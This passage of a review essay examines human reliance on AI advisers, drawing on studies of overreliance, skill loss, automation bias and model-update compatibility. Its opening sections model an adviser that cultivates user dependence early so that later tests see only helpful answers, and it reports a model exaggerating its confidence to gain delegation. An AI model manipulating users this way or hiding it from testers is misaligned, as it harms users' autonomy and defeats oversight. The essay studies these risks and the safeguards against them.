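Suppose first that influence doesn't fade (δ = 0). One cultivating message then raises influence permanently by η(1 − ε), which adds αη(1 − ε) to the reward in every later round. The adviser's patience, γ, is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. A reward two rounds away counts γ², and so on, and these weights add up to γ/(1 − γ). The message is therefore worth sending if

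$$\alpha\,\eta\,(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}>c$$

Setting ε to zero gives γ*, the patience above which the first cultivating message pays. Solving for ε gives ε̂, the influence at which the adviser stops:

$$\gamma^*=\frac{c}{\alpha\eta+c},\qquad \hat\varepsilon=1-\frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\,\eta\,\gamma}$$

In Oberman's example, α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01. An adviser loses 0.1 points by sending a cultivating message and gains back at most 0.01 points a round, so it would send one only if its patience is above 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At a patience of 0.95, the adviser stops cultivating once its influence reaches about 47%, and at 0.99 it continues to about 90%.

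Oberman proves that, without fading, the best plan is to do all the cultivating at the start. At a patience of 0.95, this means 64 cultivating messages in a row, followed by only helpful answers. Someone who tested the adviser after the 64th message would find nothing wrong with its answers, even though the adviser would still have the influence it had built up.

The result is sensitive to whether reliance fades between messages. If it does, the threshold becomes c/(αη + c(1 − δ)). A 5% loss between messages would raise the threshold to about 0.952, so an adviser with a patience of 0.95 would never cultivate reliance.

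Economists have studied similar investments by companies whose customers find it costly to switch suppliers. Such a company may charge low prices to attract customers and higher ones once they are committed. Its incentive to invest rises smoothly with its patience, whereas Oberman's adviser doesn't invest at all if its patience is below the threshold. Oberman also compares the model to Becker and Murphy's 1988 theory of addiction, in which past consumption builds a habit that fades with disuse. Impatience makes addiction more likely in that theory because the consumer is the one planning, but in Oberman's model the adviser plans, and it is more likely to build the habit if it is patient.

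### What each safeguard limits

Oberman measures harm by what a person can still achieve, judged by the goals they had at the start:

$$\text{loss}=\underbrace{(V_0-V_t)}_{\text{past steering}}+\underbrace{(V_t-W_t)}_{\text{lost control}}-\underbrace{B_t}_{\text{actual help}}$$

V₀ is the value the person could have achieved alone from her original situation, and V_t is the value she could achieve alone from her present one. W_t is the value she can now guarantee whatever the adviser says, and B_t is how much better the adviser's actual messages are for her than the worst it could send. In the numerical example, the person on her own would always choose a hard task worth 1 point, while the adviser recommends an easy one worth nothing. When the adviser's influence is 47%, she can guarantee only 0.53 points a round. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, she would lose nothing overall,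 but she would still depend on it to keep doing so.

One possible safeguard combines a check at launch that people rarely follow the adviser with a rule that no message may change behavior by more than the adviser's current influence. Every message satisfies this rule automatically, because advice affects only the share of behavior that follows it, so influence can climb from zero to 47% without breaking the rule. A message meant to build reliance can also recommend what the person would have done anyway, so a test of how much each message changes behavior may not detect it. Regular measurements of influence would reveal the growth, but someone would still have to limit it.

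That limit would be a cap, which holds influence below a fixed level, ε̄, for as long as people use the system. A hospital might impose one by making its doctors decide most cases without the software. Oberman proves that a cap limits lost control to ε̄/(1 − γ)², but this guarantees little unless the cap is very strict. With γ at 0.95, all future rounds together are worth at most 20 points. A 2% cap limits the loss to 8 points, while a 5% cap limits it to 20, the full amount, and so guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and in the numerical example a 2% cap would limit the loss to 0.4 points. But a cap strict enough to guarantee much would also block most of the adviser's useful influence, and the adviser would still gain by cultivating reliance up to the cap.

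A periodic reset returns influence to its starting level after a fixed number of messages, so the adviser has less time to recover its investment. If influence returns to zero, cultivating pays only in sessions longer than

$$\tau^*=1+\frac{\ln\hat\varepsilon}{\ln\gamma}$$

At a patience of 0.95, the threshold is about 15.6 messages. In a 15-message session, a cultivating message at the start adds about 0.097 points to later approval, just under the 0.1 needed to justify sending it. In a 16-message session it adds 0.102, which is enough. Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first, because the best plan for 16 messages includes only one cultivating message and raises influence to 1%. In a 100-message session, the adviser would send 54 cultivating messages and raise influence to about 42%.

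A cap limits how much control an adviser can have, whatever its incentives. A short enough reset removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance, but the adviser could still have a lot of influence within a session if users trusted it from the start or if it built reliance unintentionally.

Resetting people's reliance may also be difficult. Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but wiping the assistant's memory wouldn't change the driver's habits. Developers could instead remove the incentive by training the adviser only on approval given in the same short session as its advice. The driver's reliance would still carry over to the next session, but the adviser would get no reward for having built it.

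Neither the cap nor the resets reverse past steering. Suppose an adviser keeps urging a homeowner to sell a house that she could never afford to buy back, and a cap holds the chance that each message persuades her at 2%. The chance that she still owns the house after 100 messages is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Resets wouldn't bring the house back, and the adviser could rebuild a little influence in each session. Oberman therefore argues for installing both safeguards before people start to use the system.

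### How realistic the assumptions are

The incentive to cultivate depends on approval rising with reliance, which Oberman assumes without testing. If α were 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and an adviser with a patience of 0.95 would have no reason to cultivate. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) suggests that approval does not always rise with reliance. Over more than a year, 114 people's ratings of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, while both their positive and negative attitudes toward AI weakened. But attitudes toward AI in general may not predict how people rate a particular answer.

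A single number for reliance also leaves out important differences. A driver may trust an assistant on motorways but not in her own neighborhood, and someone who checks advice before following it is safer than someone who never checks. Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. When they could see others accepting answers unchecked, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making other people's checking visible reversed the effect. A designer could therefore reduce overreliance without reducing use of the AI, but Oberman's single number can't represent that difference.

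The model also assumes that people who don't follow the advice ignore it completely, whereas a driver who hears "turn right" might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who used the advice as well as possible could guarantee at least as much as the model predicts, so the model may overstate the loss. Real people can also draw the wrong conclusions from what they read. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulated users became almost certain of a falsehood significantly more often when a chatbot invented evidence to flatter them than when it did so without flattery. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work.

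### When good advice builds reliance

The least realistic assumption is probably that helpful answers build no reliance, since people have good reason to return to an adviser that is usually right. Suppose that in Oberman's example a helpful answer has an η of 0.005, half that of a cultivating message. At a patience of 0.95, a cultivating message would then bring the adviser at most 0.087 points of extra approval, less than its cost, so the adviser would never send one. Yet after 200 helpful answers the adviser's influence would be about 63%, higher than the level at which the adviser in the original example stopped cultivating.

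The essay *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* describes this as a loop in which good advice leads people to practice less, making it more attractive to ask again. Its author mostly accepts the objection that people have always handed small tasks to maps and calculators. But a calculator takes over only arithmetic, whereas a general assistant can take over deciding what to do. A good assistant's mistakes are also seldom clear enough to warn people, unlike those of a bad map that leads them to the wrong town. The author is about 80% confident that the loop exists but only 40% confident that it leads to lasting disempowerment.

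Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a similar loop, in which people delegate more when the AI outperforms them:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta)-\Delta\,p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\kappa\,p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2-(1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

In the model, the person's skill, θ, and the AI's skill, θ_a, range from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates. The person's skill rises with practice and fades at a rate set by Δ when they delegate. When the person makes larger errors than the AI, they delegate more, at a rate set by κ. Almost everyone ends up either fully skilled and working alone or unskilled and delegating everything.

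Small differences in how much a person delegates at the start can decide whether they end up skilled or unskilled. When the AI's skill θ_a is 0.5 and Δ = 2, a person as skilled as the AI ends up unskilled if they begin by delegating more than a third of their tasks, and fully skilled if they delegate less. If the AI's skill were 0.8, the same person would end up unskilled if they began by delegating more than about 11%, and possibly even with less. A better AI can therefore increase the risk of losing skill, even though it has no incentive to build reliance. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show general patterns, so its extreme outcomes are not forecasts.

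Oberman says that neither a cap nor a reset prevents skills from fading with disuse, but Huang and Vishnoi's equations suggest that a cap on delegation could help. If Δ is 2 and people can never delegate more than 20% of their tasks, skill settles at 0.67 or higher.

It is unclear how much skill people lose in the long run when they rely on AI help. The randomized trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that AI help made people less persistent and worse at working without it. But Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, caution that early studies haven't established a lasting decline after the help ends.

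### Whether patience makes an adviser more dangerous

In Oberman's model, bad advice never makes people rely on the adviser less. If people can discover bad advice, a patient adviser has a reason to protect its reputation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user hears the AI's stated confidence and then either delegates or does the task herself. If she delegates, she sees the result and updates her view of the AI's honesty and ability. A sufficiently impatient AI always exaggerates its confidence, while a more patient one may hold back to protect future fees. Patience has the opposite effect in Oberman's model.

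But concern for its reputation doesn't make the AI fully honest. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the AI could exaggerate without hurting its reputation. When Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the AI's role, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks they had told it that it would probably fail.

Reputation also works poorly when people miss bad advice. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller with a public honesty score that rises when the seller admits a fault and falls when a buyer detects a lie. Undetected lies don't affect the score. If the seller lies about half of its faulty products and buyers detect one lie in five, the score settles at about 83%, well above the true honesty rate of 50%. They show that the seller's whole gain from managing its score comes from such gaps between the score and its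 true honesty rate, and disappears if buyers correct for undetected lies. A user who seldom learns how advice turned out would have trouble making that correction.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) propose training AI with longer-term goals. They argue that current training relies too heavily on immediate satisfaction and neglects gradual harms such as lost skills. In Oberman's model, however, the adviser has a reason to cultivate reliance because it is rewarded for long-term approval. The two views are compatible if the longer-term reward measures how well people do by their own standards. Denton and colleagues also warn against reducing long-term goals to engagement or continued use, as many recommendation systems have done.

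Designers could also make an adviser ignore all effects of its answers, which *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls "consequence-blindness". Such an adviser would have no reason to cultivate reliance, but its answers could still lead people to rely on it more.

Oberman's results describe the best strategy for an adviser, but training may not find it. In simulated conversations, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tested choosing replies to maximize predicted long-term retention. This raised predicted retention less than half as much as using a mixture of objectives, because the long-term signal barely differed between candidate replies.

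## How well people tell good AI advice from bad

If people accept right advice much more often than wrong advice, there is little reason to take the choice away from them. The largest review of the earlier evidence, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The losses came mainly from tasks where people had to make a decision, and results were better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

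People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were more accurate than the AI, but they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

The same pattern could arise even if everyone judged advice equally well. Suppose someone accepts half of the advice that would correct them and a fifth of the advice that would mislead them. If they are right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, their joint accuracy is 82.2%, higher than either alone. If the accuracies are reversed, the same habits give 79.2%, slightly below the AI's 80%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well people tell good advice from bad. Several recent experiments measure this ability more directly by controlling whether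 the advice is right.

### When all the advice is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI, which was almost always wrong because such details rarely appear in online text.

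In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with AI declined only 3%. In the other four, when no money was at stake, the rate was 17% to 36% without AI and 1% to 6% with it. Across the experiments, people with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 76 out of 100, and those without it averaged 30.

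People did more than fill gaps in their knowledge with the AI's answers, because they also gave up right answers that they would otherwise have given. When all the advice is wrong, the joint-accuracy formula reduces to

$$\text{joint accuracy}=p_H(1-F)$$

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. When that answer was wrong, people got 7% of questions right, compared with 27% without it. This implies a false-alarm rate, F, of about 0.74, meaning that wrong advice led people to miss about three-quarters of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

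This design can't measure the hit rate, because almost none of the advice was right. Someone who accepted every recommendation would do terribly in this experiment but very well with an AI that is usually right. It is also reasonable to say "I don't know" less often when there are good grounds to trust the adviser. Participants may have arrived with such trust because better models, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

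### Right and wrong advice compared

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, mixed good and bad AI advice on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer on some puzzles and argued confidently for the tempting one on others. Another 121 people worked alone.

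In a study by Shaw and Nave, people consulted a chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting wrong answer on their own.

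Accuracy is a fairer measure. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If they never abandoned an answer that the chatbot agreed with, these figures imply a hit rate of about 0.46 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.31. Both rates include the times when people didn't consult the chatbot. The resulting d′, the measure of discrimination introduced with the joint-accuracy formula, is about 0.4. People with the chatbot still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people alone.

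Jones and colleagues measured the two rates more directly. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever the chatbot disagreed with a participant, exactly one of them was right. The table compares their results with the estimate from Shaw and Nave.

| Experiment | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| Jones and colleagues, first conversation, person felt sure | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
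| Fifth conversation, person felt unsure | 0.76 | 0.82 | −0.2 |
| Fifth conversation, person felt sure, newer chatbot | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| Fifth conversation, person felt sure, human adviser | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

When people felt sure of their own answer, they could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, probably because they knew something about the subject. When they felt unsure, the chatbot was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was slightly negative, but that could easily be chance. This is a serious problem for leaving the final decision to people, since they need advice most on the questions where they are least able to judge it.

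The chatbot may also have been unusually hard to judge. Jones and colleagues instructed it to argue as persuasively as it could, whereas an ordinary assistant might admit some doubt. The human advisers had the same instructions, but people seem to have been better at telling their good advice from bad, although the difference was not statistically significant. When human advisers argued for a false answer, they persuaded people 26% of the time if they themselves had earlier rejected that answer, compared with 43% if they had believed it. Perhaps they argued less well for claims they thought were false.

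### Advice people have reason to distrust

Even a clear reason for suspicion may not make people more careful. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

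The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers told participants that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less. Disclosure is a common remedy for biased advice, but these participants apparently didn't discount the bank chatbot's advice, even though one fund was plainly better.

It is less clear whether disliking AI protects people from its bad advice. Musso notes in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that people may prefer human advisers to AI, but that it is uncertain how this preference affects their use of the advice. A survey that finds widespread suspicion of AI therefore doesn't show that people will reject its mistaken advice.

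Trust seems to matter in some settings. In the puzzle experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. But none of these studies shows that general suspicion helps people tell good advice from bad, since a person who distrusts all AI advice would reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

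### What the advice gives people to check

How well people tell good advice from bad also depends on what they can learn from the advice. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the chatbot conversation with a single line stating the answer. Among people who never learned the correct answers, this line was no more persuasive when it was right (25%) than when it was wrong (32%). In conversation, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Talking to the chatbot made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, but it also gave them arguments they could test against what they knew.

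Arguments help only if people can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a pattern, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers selected the problems so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them.

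On the visual puzzles, people alone were right 24.6% of the time, and any form of AI support raised this to between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation, a heat map or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw a written explanation from a language model corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. The written explanation may have made the AI's errors harder to notice, but this difference could be due to chance.

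In a separate test on the same kind of puzzle, 27 people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

The results on the logic questions were very different.

| Support on LSAT questions | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
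|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations led people to accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, so they did better than the AI alone. This is probably because people can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. Each condition had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so at least one of them may be a mistake. But the advantage in accuracy was large: 17 points over the next-best form of support.

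Even with the best explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers. Some may have suspected an error without being able to find the right answer, as in the MMLU teaching studies. Letting people refer doubtful cases to a colleague would make better use of their suspicions.

### Whether paying for accuracy helps

Participants in experiments often have little to lose by accepting wrong advice, so they might be more careful in real life. To test this, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged when they declined to answer. Under these rules, answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

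In the first of the three experiments with payments, money barely increased how often people with AI declined to answer. In the second, the researchers reminded participants of the payments before every question. The share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among people without it. People with AI also consulted it less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and answered 16% of questions correctly instead of 11%.

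Payment had a clearer effect on whether people followed the advice. In the experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and, by the same calculation as before, lowered the false-alarm rate from about 0.74 to 0.48. People can evidently resist some wrong advice when they have a reason to try. But they still answered far too many questions. They declined 7% and got 79% wrong, losing an average of about 6.5 cents per question, compared with about 0.7 cents for people without AI.

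These results can't show whether payment made people more discerning or just less willing to accept advice, because the advice was wrong. Shaw and Nave tested incentives with both correct and incorrect advice, and told people after each puzzle whether they had been right. Participants gained more from the incentives when the chatbot was right, which suggests that paying people doesn't just make them reject all advice, although wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

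The stakes in both studies were small. A doctor has far stronger reasons to avoid a mistake, but also less time and many other patients. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people overloaded by a task may accept the AI's output without properly checking it. Higher stakes would help only if people also had time to check the advice.

### Experts and training

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers with no special knowledge of the subject. Experts should be better at spotting bad advice, but they don't always look for it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a case in which lawyers submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. They could have discovered this by looking up the cases.

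*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

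Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected scores only in those three cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each.

The trial shows that wrong advice still misled doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. An untrained group might have lost 40 points on the flawed cases, or the same 28. To find out, researchers would have to assign doctors to training at random and then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. Without the right advice, they couldn't tell whether training had helped doctors spot errors or had only made them reject more advice of any kind.

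Unlike the courses built around IntegrAI or selected examples, general training of this kind doesn't show people where a particular AI fails. Feedback on individual answers helps more, but it also has limits. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned after each of four conversations that the chatbot had been wrong. It still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question that they felt unsure about.

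### When errors become rare

As AI improves, it makes fewer errors, but people may find each one harder to notice. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the fifth question was always one the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. After feedback on a reliable chatbot, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer to follow it, compared with 38% without feedback. Feedback that protects people from an unreliable adviser can therefore also make them more likely to accept a reliable adviser's occasional mistake.

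These people had a sensible reason to switch to the reliable chatbot's answer. It had disagreed with them twice before on questions where they felt sure, and it had been right both times. This suggested that the chatbot's answers were a better guide on such questions than their own confidence. They were wrong to switch this time, but a policy of switching could still serve them well over many questions.

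The more accurate the AI is, the better people must also be at telling good advice from bad to improve on its accuracy. In the earlier example of a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, 1,000 cases include 140 where only the person is right and 240 where only the AI is. If the person keeps their own answer in half of the 140, they must accept the AI's advice in at least 170 of the 240 to do as well as the AI alone. That is a hit rate of 0.71 and a d′ of about 0.55, slightly better than people achieved in the puzzle experiment.

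With an AI that is 98% accurate, only the person is right in 14 cases, and only the AI in 294. Someone who correctly rejects the AI's advice in half of the 14 can wrongly reject it in at most 7 of the 294 without becoming less accurate than the AI alone. That requires a hit rate of 0.976 and a d′ of about 2.0, far higher than any in the experiments above. Agarwal and colleagues similarly project that people who made every decision with GPT-5.6 Sol's help would be less accurate than the model alone.

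With such an AI, rejecting right advice is a greater danger to accuracy than accepting wrong advice. A person with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 would get only 87% of cases right, because they would correct about 8 of the AI's errors but reject right advice in about 118 cases. That trade would be worthwhile only if the AI's errors did about 14 times as much harm, on average, as the errors the person introduced. They might in some jobs. For example, a doctor may be right to order many unnecessary second scans if the software's rare mistakes are missed cancers.

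## Whether people's reliance stays the same when the AI changes

Onboarding and joint training both begin by measuring how people rely on an AI and assume the measurement will still hold later. This assumption can fail if developers replace the AI and people apply their old habits to a model with different errors. It can also fail while the AI stays the same, because people learn from the advice they receive.

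### When a more accurate AI leads to worse decisions

An update made the readmission software more accurate overall, but it began to make mistakes on elderly patients, whose cases the doctor had learned to trust it with. Bansal and colleagues tested this kind of update in a web game where online workers decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves and could only learn where Marvin went wrong, for instance on every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

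Marvin, the AI, began with 80% accuracy. After 75 of the 150 boxes, the researchers switched most workers to a version with 85% accuracy. When the new version made no new errors, workers' scores rose. When it did make new errors, workers scored lower than those who had kept the less accurate version, until they learned the new error pattern.

Suppose a worker knows exactly which 20 boxes in 100 the old Marvin gets wrong. She computes those and accepts the other 80, earning $3.20. If she keeps the same habits with the new version, which makes 15 errors, she still earns $3.20 if all the errors fall among the boxes she computes, but only 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents if they all fall among the boxes she accepts.

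The game probably exaggerates the immediate damage, because a doctor can sometimes see that a recommendation is wrong. But workers learned the result after every box, so they could recover faster than most doctors.

### Backward-compatible updates

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. By analogy, Bansal and colleagues call an AI update compatible with a particular user if it is right in every case where she trusted the old version and the old version was right. Developers rarely know whom each user trusts on what, so a stricter aim is to keep every correct answer. The compatibility score measures how close an update comes:

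$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Ordinary training can produce models with low compatibility scores. The researchers trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and compared them on three tasks. For predicting deaths in the hospital, a linear model's ROC-AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. The other scores, for linear models and small neural networks, ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. These scores may be unusually low because many updates involve a smaller change than a 25-fold increase in data.

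Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_c=L(x,y,h_2)+\lambda_c\cdot\mathbb{1}\{h_1(x)=y\}\cdot L(x,y,h_2)$$

h₁ is the old model, h₂ is the new one, y is the correct answer and L is the log-loss. The middle factor is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. Each case that the old model got right therefore counts 1 + λ_c times. With λ_c = 1, a new error is weighted twice as heavily in training as an error the old model also made.

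The penalty improved compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but achieving very high compatibility reduced accuracy much more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was less reliable.

Compatibility with the previous version is worth a loss of accuracy only if people have already formed habits using that version. A newly hired doctor gains nothing from compatibility, and a hospital that always chose the compatible version for its current staff might give up accuracy that later staff could have used. Staff could be retrained instead, but Bansal and colleagues point out that updates may be frequent, may change many answers, and may be impossible to summarize in a form people can learn.

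### How much changes between language models

A new version of a language model can also get questions wrong that the previous version got right, even when it is better overall. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

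| Update | Months between releases | Change in MMLU-Pro accuracy | Right answers lost, MMLU-Pro | Right answers lost, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 7 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 3 | −0.6 points | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 5 | +1.8 points | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 3 | +8.2 points | 27.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 2 | +14.2 points | 24.7% | 4.9% |

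The compatibility score is 1 minus the share of lost answers, so Qwen3 scores about 0.71 on MMLU-Pro and 0.97 on GSM8K. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Qwen2.5 was right on only about 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and it had been unsure about most of the answers that were later lost. A user who could see its confidence might not have relied on those answers. On programming problems, however, the old model's confidence predicted much less well which answers would be lost.

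A new model can fail on problems its predecessor solved, though this should happen less often with stronger models. On the GSM8K math benchmark, where Qwen2.5 was already right about 90% of the time, over a third of Qwen3's mistakes were on problems Qwen2.5 had solved. A person who had learned to trust Qwen2.5 on those problems would have had no reason to check Qwen3's answers.

Developers have tried to limit the losses when a model changes. *MUSCLE* (2024) extends compatibility from classifiers to models that generate text, and proposes an adapter, a small trained addition that keeps a new version's answers closer to the old one's. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they examined, because it also discarded correct answers from the new model. Their study measured how often answers change,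 but nobody used the models to make decisions, so it doesn't show how people respond.

### When people change and the AI does not

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) asked doctors to each diagnose 30 written cases with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after every case. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Part of each gap may come from differences between trusting and wary doctors rather than from changes in any one doctor's trust.

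The researchers argue that these results undermine systems such as Modiste, from *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, which learns what kind of help suits each person but assumes that their response to each kind stays the same. Adapting to changes in trust, by showing arguments for the AI's answer when trust was low and against it when trust was high, reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. But the system had to keep asking people how much they trusted it, because their behavior alone didn't predict their trust well enough.

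*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), however, found that each person's rate of overreliance stayed about the same throughout the experiment. The two findings are compatible if people have different average rates of overreliance and vary around them from case to case. A designer could then predict who will rely too much on the AI, but would find it harder to predict in which cases.

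### Advice that changes what people know

Over a longer period, an AI can also change how well people understand the task. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model software that chooses which tests a doctor sees. The doctor then predicts a patient's risk from the results. If the test results are independent and on a common scale, her average squared error is

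$$\text{error}=\sum_{i\ \text{not shown}}a_i^2+\sum_{i\ \text{shown}}(a_i-h_i)^2$$

Here aᵢ is how much test i matters, and hᵢ is how much the doctor thinks it matters. Suppose the true weights of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but she believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Showing her all three gives an error of 0.2525, mostly because she overreacts to test 1. Showing her only tests 2 and 3 gives an error of 0.0925, so software fitted to her present beliefs would hide test 1, the most informative one.

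Now suppose she learns a test's true weight after seeing it once. With all three tests, her error is zero from the second patient on. With only tests 2 and 3, it falls to 0.09 and stays there, because she never learns about test 1. Hiding test 1 therefore gives a lower total error over the first two patients (0.1825 against 0.2525) but a higher total over the first three (0.2725 against 0.2525).

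This is a problem for anyone who fits an AI to people's habits. The doctor would still misunderstand test 1 only because the software gave her no chance to learn, so the software's model of her would still look accurate. Noti and colleagues prove that the more weight the software gives to future patients, the more informative the tests it should show.

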